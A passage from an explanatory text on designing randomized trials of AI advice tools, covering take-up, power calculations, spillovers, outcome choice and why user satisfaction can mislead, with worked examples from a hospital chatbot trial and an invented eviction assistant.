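A fall of 27 points is very large for so little contact. The logs contain 1,192 exchanges across 956 visits, so at least three quarters of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Allowing only for chance, the effect could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 34 points. The estimate also assumes that the link had no effect on patients who didn't open it. If the hospital's message prompted some patients to read about their symptoms elsewhere, and this lowered prescriptions by one point among those who never opened the chatbot, the effect of use would be about 22 points. Estimating the effect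 of the offer doesn't require this assumption. The 27-point estimate also can't be used to predict what would happen if every patient used the chatbot, since those who ignored the link may respond differently.

The changes match the advice the chatbot gave. It attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medication in 11.4% of their messages, and the chatbot did so in 58.9% of its replies. The effects were concentrated among doctors who had told the researchers they were open to patients' own knowledge.

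The researchers attribute the slant to developers' fear of legal liability, since a developer risks more by recommending a drug than by recommending a test. They gave the same opening messages to six other language models. When these models mentioned a test, they recommended it without reservation 92% to 99% of the time, compared with only 10% to 56% for medicines. The wide range for medicines suggests that design choices matter, but it does not establish that fear of liability is the motive. It may also be reasonable to suggest tests and be cautious about drugs when the adviser cannot examine the patient.

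In a survey, 83.3% of patients with the offer were very satisfied with their visits, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer of them intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90%), and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records show no difference in whether patients bought the prescribed drugs or completed the tests.

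The researchers decline to say whether the net effect was good or bad. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may mean less waste, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. The extra tests may have found real illness or only added cost. Patients who follow advice less closely may avoid unnecessary treatment or refuse treatment that would help. A trial that measured patients' health some months later could have answered more of these questions. The follow-up records, from October to December 2025, cover only later visits. By then prescribing had returned to normal, and there was weak evidence that patients from the offer group were still getting more tests.

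### How many tenants the city needs

The hospital could detect a change of 2.7 points because it had more than 11,000 visits to compare. For an outcome that either happens or does not, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal arms:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of participants with the outcome in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so an assistant with no effect would produce a "significant" difference, in either direction, one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as the researchers suppose.

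In the invented city, suppose that 50% of tenants answer the court in time without the assistant and that using it adds 10 percentage points. If everyone with a code used it, 60% of the arm given codes would answer in time. The squared bracket at the start of the formula is 7.84, the variation term is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01, so the city needs about 385 tenants in each arm. If fewer people with a code used the assistant, the city would need many more tenants.

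| Take-up | Answer in time, with a code | Effect of the offer | Tenants needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 10 points | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 17% | 51.7% | 1.7 points | 13,600 |

Halving take-up halves the effect of the offer. Because the formula divides by the square of that effect, the number of participants needed is roughly proportional to one over take-up squared. A trial with 50% take-up needs four times as many people as one with full take-up, and a trial with 17% take-up needs about 35 times as many. At the hospital's take-up, the city would need about 27,000 tenants across two arms, more than half the number of eviction cases landlords file in Los Angeles County in a year.

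Low take-up is normal. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* notes that not every household wants a loan, an insurance policy or a training course, and that few programmes reach everyone even when they aim to. The city should measure take-up in a small pilot before it fixes the size of the trial. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* suggests checking again midway, with the option of enrolling more people. It also warns that researchers can rarely recover lost statistical power afterwards without assumptions they cannot verify. Calculating the effect of use does not recover it, because dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in use between the groups enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate.

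The rule assumes that the effect of use stays the same whatever the take-up. McKenzie's *Designing and Analyzing Powerful Experiments* lists higher take-up among the ways to make a trial more informative, but McKenzie has also cautioned that raising it can help less than expected. If the few who use the assistant are the ones it helps most, a trial needs fewer people than the rule implies. At 17% take-up with a gain of 20 points for each user, about 3,400 tenants per arm would be enough. If the users are the ones it helps least, the trial needs more people than the rule implies. That seems more likely for evictions, because the tenants who leave their post unopened may have the most to gain. McKenzie still advises planning by the rule, as the cautious choice.

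A city could also hold the lottery after tenants respond to the offer. Every tenant would receive a letter with a link, and the lottery would send those who clicked either to the assistant or to a page with the deadline and the legal-aid number. Take-up among the people in the lottery would then be close to 100%, as it was at the Harvard clinic, where everyone had already called to ask for help. If 17% of tenants clicked, the city would need to send about 4,500 letters to find the 770 people for both arms. The result would be narrower, though, because it would cover only people who click. Some of those sent to the plain page would also go straight to a general chatbot, because they had just decided that they wanted advice.

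All these numbers assume that the assistant adds 10 points for each user. J-PAL calls choosing the smallest effect worth detecting the hardest part of the calculation, and has no universal rule for it. The choice depends on what would matter to the people involved and what the research would cost. A city that would pay for the assistant even if it added only 5 points for each user needs about four times as many tenants in every row.

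### What a null result from a small trial means

Suppose that the city plans for full take-up and enrols 385 tenants per arm, but only half of those with a code use it. If the assistant still adds 10 points for each user, the trial has less than a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. At 17% take-up the chance is about 8%, compared with 5% if the assistant had no effect.

With 385 tenants per arm, the confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the observed difference. If the arms come out exactly equal, the effect of the offer could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 7. At half take-up, the effect of use could be anything from a loss of 14 to a gain of 14, a range that includes the true 10. The trial would be inconclusive. J-PAL's *Six rules of thumb for understanding statistical power* warns that a trial like this can damage the reputation of a programme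 that may work.

Greiner and Pattanayak did a similar check on their own null result, for which the adjusted interval ran from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. They simulated 10,000 trials in which the offer truly raised the win rate by 5 points, and about 40% of them produced a gap no larger than the one in the actual trial. That share fell to about 20% with a true gain of 10 points and about 5% with a true gain of 15. They describe the last two figures as odds of four to one and nineteen to one against gains that large. Strictly, the figures measure how often such gains would produce so small a gap, not how probable those gains are. The trial still makes a very large benefit unlikely and leaves a moderate one open. Greiner and Pattanayak also remind readers who favour the top of the interval that the data are about equally compatible with the bottom.

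### Tenants who share a building, and tenants who disappear

The formula assumes that each tenant's outcome is independent of the others. Tenants in the same building often have the same landlord and may raise the same defence, such as a broken boiler, so their cases tend to have similar outcomes. If the city assigns whole buildings to an arm, 20 tenants in one building provide less information than 20 tenants in different buildings. The sample-size manual from 3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, gives formulas for such clustered trials. The usual correction multiplies the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 if they are no more alike than those of people in different clusters to 1 if they are identical.

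With 20 cases per building, even a ρ of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 1.95, so each arm needs about 3,050 tenants rather than 1,560, spread over some 150 buildings. Adding tenants in the same buildings helps much less than adding buildings. Advisers create clusters too. If a single paralegal makes all the calls in an arm, researchers cannot separate the effect of a call from the effect of that paralegal's skill.

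The hospital researchers avoided most of this problem by drawing lots for each appointment, so every doctor in the larger group saw patients of both kinds. When they also allowed for similarity among each doctor's patients, the effects on prescriptions and tests remained significant, but the effect on return visits did not. In simulations of clustered trials, *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials* found that estimates of the effect of use were too high, and more so when more people ignored the offer. The bias was small, but the highest rate of non-use in the reported results was 40%, far below the hospital's 83%.

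Some participants also can't be traced when researchers try to record their outcomes. If the city expects to lose one tenant in five this way, it can enrol 1,950 per arm to end up with 1,560. The comparison may still be biased, however. Suppose that half of the tenants in each arm keep their homes, so the assistant has no effect. Everyone who keeps a home answers the follow-up survey. Among tenants who lose theirs, half answer in the control arm but 70% answer in the assistant arm, because the assistant has their current phone numbers. Among respondents, 67% of the control arm but only 59% of the assistant arm would have kept their homes, and the city would wrongly conclude that the assistant lowered the share by 8 percentage points.

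When people both ignore the help and drop out of the data, even the estimated effect of the offer may be wrong, according to *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*. Official records are the best protection, because the court has a record of a tenant's answer whether or not the tenant replies to a survey. At the hospital, patients missed 6.6% of appointments, at similar rates in all groups, so the records gave a fair comparison. The survey was weaker evidence, because about 11% of patients with the offer answered it, compared with 13.5% of the others, and nobody knows how those who didn't answer felt about their visits.

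### Help that reaches other people

All of this assumes that one tenant's code does not affect another tenant's case. Spillovers can break that assumption in several ways and can make the assistant look better or worse than it is.

- Tenants with the assistant may stop calling the legal-aid line, so tenants in the other arm get through sooner. Both arms benefit, and the difference between them understates what the assistant achieved.
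- More tenants may file answers and ask for hearings in a court whose workload is already rising. Judges then have less time for everyone, including tenants without a code, and the comparison between the arms misses this harm.
- The assistant may help its users at other tenants' expense. Suppose that 1,000 tenants are in two equal arms and the city has an emergency rent fund that can save 100 homes. Without the assistant, 50 tenants in each arm get the money. With it, users apply faster, and the split becomes 70 to 30. The trial reports a gain of 8 percentage points, but the assistant has not saved a single additional home.

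A trial that randomizes only individuals cannot detect these spillovers, just as the Harvard trial could not detect the benefit of the rule change that the clinic obtained. A two-layer design adds a comparison group that the spillovers don't reach. Researchers first randomly choose which places or advisers will have offers, and then which people there will receive one. They can then measure spillovers by comparing people without an offer in those places with people in places that had no offers.

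*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to test whether help with finding a job simply takes jobs from other people. The French government had hired private agencies to give young graduates intensive help, with a personal caseworker and weekly meetings. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they drew lots to decide what share of the eligible graduates in each area would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then drew lots within each area to choose the individuals. Of the graduates offered help, 35% enrolled. Among those who were out of work at the start, 43% did. Eight months later, 79% of the sample answered a survey, with almost equal response rates in the two arms.

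| Comparison | What it measures | Hospital: any prescription | France: stable job after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without an offer, same doctor or area | Gap between the arms | −4.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Without an offer, against doctors or areas with no offers | Spillover | No detectable difference | −2.1 points |
| With an offer, against doctors or areas with no offers | Effect after spillovers | A significant fall | About +0.4 points, not significant |

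The French figures are for graduates who were out of work at the start. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have seen only the first row and reported a success. Most of the gap in that row arose because graduates without an offer did worse than similar graduates in areas where nobody received one. According to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, even the gap between graduates in the same area had disappeared after twelve months.

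The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and it was concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. In theory, the loss should also grow with the share of graduates who received offers, but it did not clearly do so. Crépon and colleagues think the trial was too small to detect such an increase, because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers. Raising the share of graduates with offers from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share among all young job seekers by less than 10 points. The losses were larger where jobs were scarce, as the theory predicts.

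Displacement also violates the assumption that an unused offer has no effect. As J-PAL explains, graduates who had an offer but did not enrol lost jobs to those who did. If displacement hurt everyone in an area equally, the help itself raised the chance of a stable job by about 5.8 points for those who enrolled (2.5 ÷ 0.43). They also lost 2.1 points to other graduates in the programme, so their net gain was 3.7 points, while everyone who did not enrol lost 2.1 points.

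The hospital trial found no such spillover. Patients without the chatbot had similar outcomes whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had it, and the doctors' habits were no different after the experiment ended. But only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' patients in the trial had used the chatbot, so the trial cannot rule out that doctors would change their habits if half of their patients arrived with its advice.

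The invented city could randomize first among buildings and then among tenants in the buildings chosen for offers. This would show whether tenants pass advice to their neighbours. It would not detect the effects of a crowded court or competition for the rent fund, because tenants from every building go before the same judges and apply to the same fund. To detect those effects, the trial would have to cover a whole state and randomize first among courthouses, each with its own rent fund. The French researchers had 235 areas and found displacement significant only at the 10% level, so a trial in a state with a few dozen courthouses could probably detect only a much larger effect.

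## Choosing outcomes that show whether people are better off

A trial can show that an assistant gets more tenants to answer the court in time without showing that it helps any of them keep their homes. Researchers can measure the effects of advice at several points, from soon after the AI's reply to much later in a person's life. Later outcomes are closer to what people want from advice, but they take longer to observe and usually cost more to measure.

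| Outcome | In the invented city | Cost of measuring it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | Lawyers grade the assistant's replies | A few days of lawyers' time | The tenant may misread or ignore a good reply |
| Knowledge | The tenant can state the deadline | A short quiz | People miss deadlines they know about |
| Intention | The tenant plans to file an answer | One question | Planning takes no effort, and people tend to give the expected reply |
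| Action taken | The court receives the answer in time | Little, if the court records it | A hopeless answer counts as much as a strong one |
| Official decision | The court orders the tenant out, or does not | Little per case, but months of waiting and many more tenants | Some tenants leave without any order |
| Later money, housing or health | The tenant's home and debts a year later | Repeated surveys and links to other records | People are hard to find, and much else has happened to them |

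### When an early result can stand in for a later one

Many evaluations of advice rely on proxies, the easier measurements in the first rows of the table. In a randomized test described in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an AI chatbot raised the accuracy of benefits caseworkers by an average of 40%, but this does not show whether families received more of the benefits they were due. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), the business plans of 36 students who had practised with an AI tool scored 67.6%, compared with 60.5% for those of 16 students who had not. A better plan may lead to a better business, but the plan scores do not measure sales.

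*Improving the Lives of Individuals in Financial Distress* (Lupica, Jimenez and colleagues, 2013) describes the same habit in research on financial education. Since 2005, US law has required people to take a course in managing money before a bankruptcy court cancels their debts. Some researchers had tested what people knew or intended to do before and after such a course, but there was little hard evidence on whether the courses kept anyone out of financial trouble later.

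A gain on a proxy can greatly overstate the gain in the real outcome. Suppose that in the invented city 70% of tenants who answer the court in time keep their homes, compared with 40% of those who don't. Half of all tenants answer in time unaided, and 60% would if everyone used the assistant. Multiplying the 10 extra answers per 100 tenants by the 30-point gap gives 3 more homes saved per 100. This estimate is too high, since part of the gap exists because organised tenants both answer the court and keep their receipts. If answering in time raises a tenant's chance of keeping their home by only 5 points, the assistant saves one home for every 200 tenants.

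Using the proxy requires far fewer tenants. With full take-up, the city needs 385 tenants per arm to detect the rise in timely answers, about 4,300 to detect a gain of 3 points in homes kept, and about 155,000 to detect a gain of half a point. A proxy is safest when earlier randomized trials of similar help have shown both results changing together.

When outcomes take years to appear, some researchers explicitly forecast them from early results. Baier (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, has registered a trial with about 4,000 young jobseekers. Baier will measure employment and earnings after six to nine months, then use a separate long-running Kenyan survey to project job quality and earnings four years ahead. The projection works only if guidance affects later outcomes entirely through the early outcomes Baier measures, and if early outcomes predict later ones for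 guided people as they do for everyone else.

### Easy and hard definitions of success

Legal-aid lawyers have objected that nobody can define a good result across many different cases. Greiner and Pattanayak answer that the difficulty depends on the area of law. Government benefits are one of the easier areas, because a claimant wants the money soon. Asylum and the cancelling of debts in bankruptcy are also easier.

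Outcomes are harder to choose in eviction cases because tenants' goals can conflict. Housing lawyers told Greiner and Pattanayak that most tenants have at least two goals a researcher can measure: avoiding a court-ordered eviction and paying the landlord as little as possible. A tenant who agrees to leave in six weeks may have the debt cancelled, while one who fights to stay may end up owing more. In Nashville, the consultancy Stout evaluated a programme of free lawyers for tenants and found that about 73% of clients had more than one goal. Nearly all wanted to avoid an eviction judgment or a forced move, and fewer than a quarter wanted to reduce what they owed, which suggests that researchers should give keeping the home more weight than reducing debt. Stout also counts each of these goals as achieved for at least 90% of the clients who had it, but there was no comparison group, so this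 reveals little about the lawyers' effect.

Success is especially hard to define in divorce and child custody cases, because one parent may want more time with the children and another may want a quick end to the dispute. One earlier study settled for measuring maintenance payments and the time taken to get a divorce. Greiner and Pattanayak add that knowing whether help changes the results is useful even when nobody can define success.

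Advice can also change what people want. A tenant may ask how to stay, learn that the arrears make this hopeless, and decide to negotiate a later moving date. If researchers ask about goals only afterwards, an assistant that talks everyone into expecting less will appear to satisfy them all. In Baier's trial, researchers ask jobseekers before the lottery how much they care about different features of a job, then use those answers to judge the job each person ends up with. But good advice sometimes corrects a mistaken preference, and this measure would count the correction as a loss. Asking again at the end and reporting both results would show how much it matters which preferences researchers use.

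Some benefits of help never appear in a court's judgment. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest asking people how fair the process was after the hearing but before they learn the result, so that winning or losing does not affect their answers. They could not see how to measure whether the court had treated someone with dignity.

*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports a Memphis trial of lawyers for tenants. To measure what the help was worth to tenants, the researchers asked applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, with a real chance of getting what they chose. On average, applicants wanted $691 to give up the lawyer. The researchers estimated the lawyer's value through fewer evictions and higher later wages at only $75. More applicants valued a lawyer for reducing stress (63%) than for fighting the eviction in court (39%). Court outcomes may therefore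 miss much of what tenants hope for. However, applicants chose before they had received any help, so their answers do not show that lawyers delivered it.

### Time as an outcome, and when to stop counting

Help can also change how long a case takes, as the delay in the Harvard trial showed. Researchers should record the time and decide in advance whom a delay helps. They also have to choose when to measure the other outcomes, and the timing can reverse a study's conclusion.

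In Memphis, about 61% of tenants without an offer of a lawyer had an eviction judgment within 180 days. Having a lawyer because of the offer cut this by 22.5 percentage points. During the first part of the trial, lawyers could help tenants apply to a public fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed, lawyers still reduced judgments in the first 30 days, but by 180 days the estimated reduction was only 8 points, and the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 21.5 points to a rise of 5.5. A trial that ran only after the fund closed and stopped at 30 days would have reported that lawyers prevent evictions, when they may mostly have postponed them. (The fund did not close at random, but Caspi and Rafkin looked for other changes at that time and found none that would explain the drop.)

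Researchers should count time from the same event for everyone, such as the day the landlord files the case. They can't count from a tenant's first use of the assistant, because one arm never receives it.

### What official records catch and miss

Caspi and Rafkin reached 39% of the tenants they tried to survey, a good rate for people in financial trouble. But response rates differed between the two arms, and between tenants with and without a judgment. For outcomes covered by both the survey and court records, the estimated effects were almost identical, which is some reason to trust the other survey results.

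The survey was still worth doing, because court records miss people who leave without a court order. About 66% of the tenants who responded had been evicted, more than a third of them informally. Court records also don't always show whether a landlord dropped a case because the tenant paid or because the tenant left. To use both sources, researchers should collect each tenant's case number, name and date of birth before the lottery and link them to the records in the same way for every arm.

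In farming, satellite images can provide some outcome data without a survey, as a court register can for legal cases. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomized the rollout of a digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in India. Surveyed farmers with access knew more, followed more of the recommended practices and reported slightly higher yields. The researchers then estimated every participating farmer's yield from satellite images of vegetation. These estimates supported the main results, although the researchers say the method still needs work.

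*Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes an AI adviser for farmers in Ghana. In a survey of 36 farmers, most estimated that the tool had saved most of their crop, and the paper concludes that it has "a direct positive impact on farmers' livelihoods". But a farmer who treats a diseased field and gets a harvest cannot know how much would have survived anyway. Farmers' reports of what they did have a similar problem. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of farmers said they had applied advice from its chatbot, FarmerChat, within 30 days. Some of them might have done the same thing without it.

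### One primary outcome, named in advance

If an assistant has no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" difference rises from 5% with a single outcome to 23% with five independent ones (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with twenty. Researchers who choose their main result after seeing the data can often find a difference to report, even if it is only chance. They should name one primary outcome in a public registry before seeing any results, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

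Current trials vary in how strictly they choose outcomes that show whether people are better off. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, the registration of a FarmerChat trial in 317 villages, lists five primary outcomes, from use of the app to farm productivity. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, a registered trial in Nigeria, lists trust and satisfaction alongside yields and profit margins. In either trial, researchers could truthfully report a gain on a primary outcome if farmers used and liked the tool but harvested no more.

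When several outcomes matter equally, researchers can correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes, so with five outcomes the threshold for each is 1%. Researchers can also combine related measures into one index, which reduces both noise and the number of tests. An index would be a poor choice for evictions, though, because it could stay the same if more people kept their homes but debt rose.

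### What legal-aid staff reported

Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal aid workers access to paid AI tools for up to two months. By the end, 90% reported that they were more productive and 75% planned to keep using the tools. According to Law360, only a quarter reported a medium to high increase in productivity.

LSC's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* reports that all participants got the AI tools and that a lottery decided which of them also received "concierge" support, meaning examples from colleagues, office hours and personal help. Those who received the support did significantly better on a range of measures, which is evidence that it helps people get more from AI tools. The 90% figure has no comparison group and rests on participants' own impressions of their work. To learn whether clients gained, the researchers would have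 had to withhold the tools from some offices for a time, count the clients served and record the results of their cases.

### Revenue and profit in Kenya

A trial in Kenya came much closer to measuring benefit. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, used Facebook advertisements in 2023 to recruit 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been trading for a year. After three surveys, the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a business adviser built on GPT-4, which they could consult on WhatsApp. The other 318 received a standard business guide. Both groups got regular reminders, so that contact alone would not cause a difference between them.

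The outcome was an index of four self-reported figures, revenue and profit over the last 7 days and over the last 30. The researchers asked for these figures four times over roughly the next two months, and 97% of participants answered every time. The 2026 *Management Science* version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* gives the final estimates, and its online appendix has the p-values.

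| Businesses | Effect of access to the AI | p-value | p-value corrected for several tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None detected | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Below the median beforehand | Nearly 10% worse | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Above the median beforehand | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the two groups | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

From the average alone, the adviser would have seemed to make no difference. The evidence for the loss among weaker businesses is better than the evidence for the gain among stronger ones, because a few very large businesses make the estimate of the gain noisy. The published abstract includes the word "may" when describing high performers' gains, but Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, leaves it out.

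The owners reported all the figures themselves. Owners with the adviser might have reported good results to please the researchers, but that would not explain why the weaker businesses reported worse ones. The short follow-up is a bigger worry because advertising costs money immediately but may bring in customers later, so some of the loss could be temporary.

The weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average, but they seem to have acted on different parts of it. Among weaker businesses, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was almost 12 percentage points higher with the AI. Stronger businesses described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers found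 it by exploring the texts afterwards. The seven possible mechanisms they had planned to test showed no consistent pattern. Time management, one of the seven, had a p-value of 0.04, which rose to 0.30 after correction.

### Testing differences without hunting for them

The split by earlier performance deserves more trust than the explanation because Otis and colleagues had planned it. They registered the analysis on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical participant answered the first follow-up survey. They named three comparisons, by earlier performance, sex and previous use of ChatGPT, and found a clear difference only for the first. With only three tests, a corrected p-value of 0.03 is fairly strong evidence. The plan was less specific about the outcome. It defined four versions of the index, and they later set aside two because those versions exaggerate the importance of businesses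 reporting zero. That is a good reason, but the results were weaker in those two versions, and naming a single version in advance would have avoided any question of whether the results influenced the choice.

A team that expects the effect to differ between groups should define the groups by something recorded before the lottery, state which group it expects to gain more, and run the lottery separately within each. It should then test the difference between the two effects. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other is not enough, because two nearly identical effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between their effects takes four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

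Researchers can also search for patterns honestly by looking in one part of the data and testing what they find in another. Otis and colleagues used such a method in the 2024 version, and again found that the businesses predicted to gain were more often those already doing well. But earlier experiments with AI on narrower tasks mostly found the largest gains among weaker workers, so the Kenyan result needs repeating.

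A trial can also tailor the help to this difference. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) worked with the French employment service and identified jobseekers who were too pessimistic about their chances. The usual advice to consider other occupations didn't address this group's problem. In a large randomized trial, messages meant to motivate them led them to search more, demand higher wages and have more success finding work, as the researchers had predicted.

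### Jobs and harvests

An earlier French trial shows that advice can change people's behaviour without measurably improving their circumstances. Bob Emploi was a website, built before modern chatbots, that used the employment agency's data to give personal advice on finding work. Its founder had suggested it could cut unemployment by up to 10%. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026) followed 212,277 jobseekers, a randomly chosen 56% of whom were encouraged to use the site. The encouragement raised use by 27 percentage points. Users changed their search methods slightly and felt more supported, but over 18 months they did no better on any measure of employment. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share who found any work, so its null result is far more informative than the Harvard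 clinic's.

Online help from people can raise employment. In *Online Buddies for Job Seekers*, de Koning, Muller and colleagues (2026) gave jobseekers in declining occupations access to a platform where they could talk to people who had recently changed occupation. Thirteen to 18 months later, those with access were 6 percentage points more likely to be employed. The two trials helped different people, so the contrast between them does not prove that human contact made the difference. Baier's Kenyan trial should be more informative, because it compares AI guidance, human guidance, both and neither within one group of jobseekers.

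Nobody yet has comparable results for AI chatbots in farming. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and household income. If practices change but yields don't, the researchers will know that the benefit was lost between those two steps. The Ethiopian trial runs until the end of 2027. The magazine Rural 21 reports that official results from separate FarmerChat tests in India and Kenya are still to come.

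### Outcomes for the invented assistant

Before the trial, the invented city asks a panel of former tenants to rank the ways an eviction case can end. The panel puts keeping the home first, and the city uses that ranking to choose which outcomes to measure.

| Role | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The court has ordered the tenant out within 180 days of the landlord's filing | Court records, all tenants |
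| Secondary | Money the tenant owes under a judgment | Court records, all tenants |
| Secondary | Days from filing to an eviction order | Court records, all tenants |
| Secondary | The tenant left without an order | Survey of a random sample, with repeated calls and visits |
| Step along the way | The tenant answered in time | Court records, all tenants |

Money owed should count as zero for tenants without a judgment. Suppose that in each arm of 100 tenants, 30 would have judgments of $1,000 and 30 would have judgments of $3,000 without the assistant. If the assistant helps 20 of the tenants facing $1,000 judgments avoid them, the average judgment in its arm rises from $2,000 to $2,500, and the assistant seems to increase debt. But the average debt across all 100 tenants falls from $1,200 to $1,000.

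The panel should also decide what the city will conclude if more tenants keep their homes but owe more. The panel might set a limit on how much extra debt is acceptable for each eviction avoided. Without such a rule, supporters and opponents of the assistant will each cite the result that favors their side.

The city plans only one test of whether the assistant helps some tenants more than others, comparing those with small and large arrears. It expects the assistant to help more when the arrears are small, because those tenants have a better chance of agreeing a repayment plan. The court files record every tenant's arrears before the lottery.

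If half of the tenants use the assistant and using it saves 3 homes per 100 users, the city needs about 17,200 tenants per arm to detect the effect on the primary outcome, compared with 1,560 for the timely answer. To enrol that many, it could run the trial for several years or join with other cities. If it can enrol only 1,560 per arm, it should make the timely answer the primary outcome and present the trial as a test of whether the assistant gets tenants to take part in their cases. It should still publish the eviction figures, which would be accurate to about 3.5 percentage points either way, so that other cities can combine them with their own.

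## Why satisfied users may be no better off

The invented city's list of outcomes does not include tenants' satisfaction with the assistant, although satisfaction is one of the easiest things to measure. A rating takes a few seconds, and about 90 answers per arm are enough to detect a rise in satisfaction from 50% to 70%, whereas detecting a change in evictions takes thousands of tenants. A developer with a small budget will therefore often know that users are pleased long before anyone knows whether the advice helped them. People can be pleased with advice that does nothing for them, for several reasons.

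### Users cannot see what would have happened otherwise

In the Harvard trial, 76% of workers who were offered a student's help won their cases, compared with 72% of those who were not. If the offer caused that whole gap and made nobody lose who would otherwise have won, about 72 of every 76 winners with an offer would have won anyway. But they had all watched a student prepare their case and a judge accept it, so they had good reason to be grateful.

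People can make this mistake even about help that lasted for years. In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a professor of medicine and social ethics at Harvard, set up a programme to keep boys in two Massachusetts cities out of crime. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the researchers matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored the boys and took them on trips. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime.

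From 1975 Joan McCord traced the men, by then in middle age, and asked those who had been in the programme whether it had helped them. Two thirds of those who replied thought it had, according to McCord (1990), in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*. But based on the records, 42% of the men who had had a counsellor had a bad outcome, compared with 32% of the others, according to McCord (1981), in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*. She counted an outcome as bad if a man had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism or serious mental illness.

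The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. The researchers looked at many outcomes, so some differences could be due to chance, although Northeastern University lists none on which the counselled men did better. A later study did not confirm the finding about early deaths. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) searched death records up to 2017 and found that 18 of the 253 counselled men and 14 of the 253 others had died before 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their study covers only deaths, so the programme may still have contributed to alcoholism or crime. But no follow-up has found the benefit that most of the men believed they had received.

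### Relief can feel like progress

A tenant who was frightened an hour ago will probably feel much better once they have a tidy draft answer, even though the court has not received anything, so a survey taken then would measure their relief.

In Google's October 2026 study of visit preparation, Barr measured the main outcomes by asking participants how prepared they felt right after they finished using the chatbot. Among users of the structured version, 73.8% felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0% of those whose version had minimal instructions. The structured version's users were also more confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%) and more satisfied (74.0% against 62.0%).

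These gains are probably more than relief, since clinicians who did not know the study's design also rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive. But the clinicians' ratings had no clear link with the patients' own (the study tested only for correlations stronger than 0.3). A patient who has worked through a list of steps may well feel prepared even if the list lacked the right questions.

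Barr also surveyed participants two weeks later, asking whether they had seen a doctor, whether the visit had gone as the chatbot had led them to expect, and whether they had raised the topics they prepared. Those questions come closer to measuring benefit, but participants answered them for only 95 of the 866 conversations, and 22 of those were with the minimal version. The study therefore leaves open whether the preparation changed the doctor's visit or anyone's health.

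### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that followed up with participants after their first impressions had faded. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

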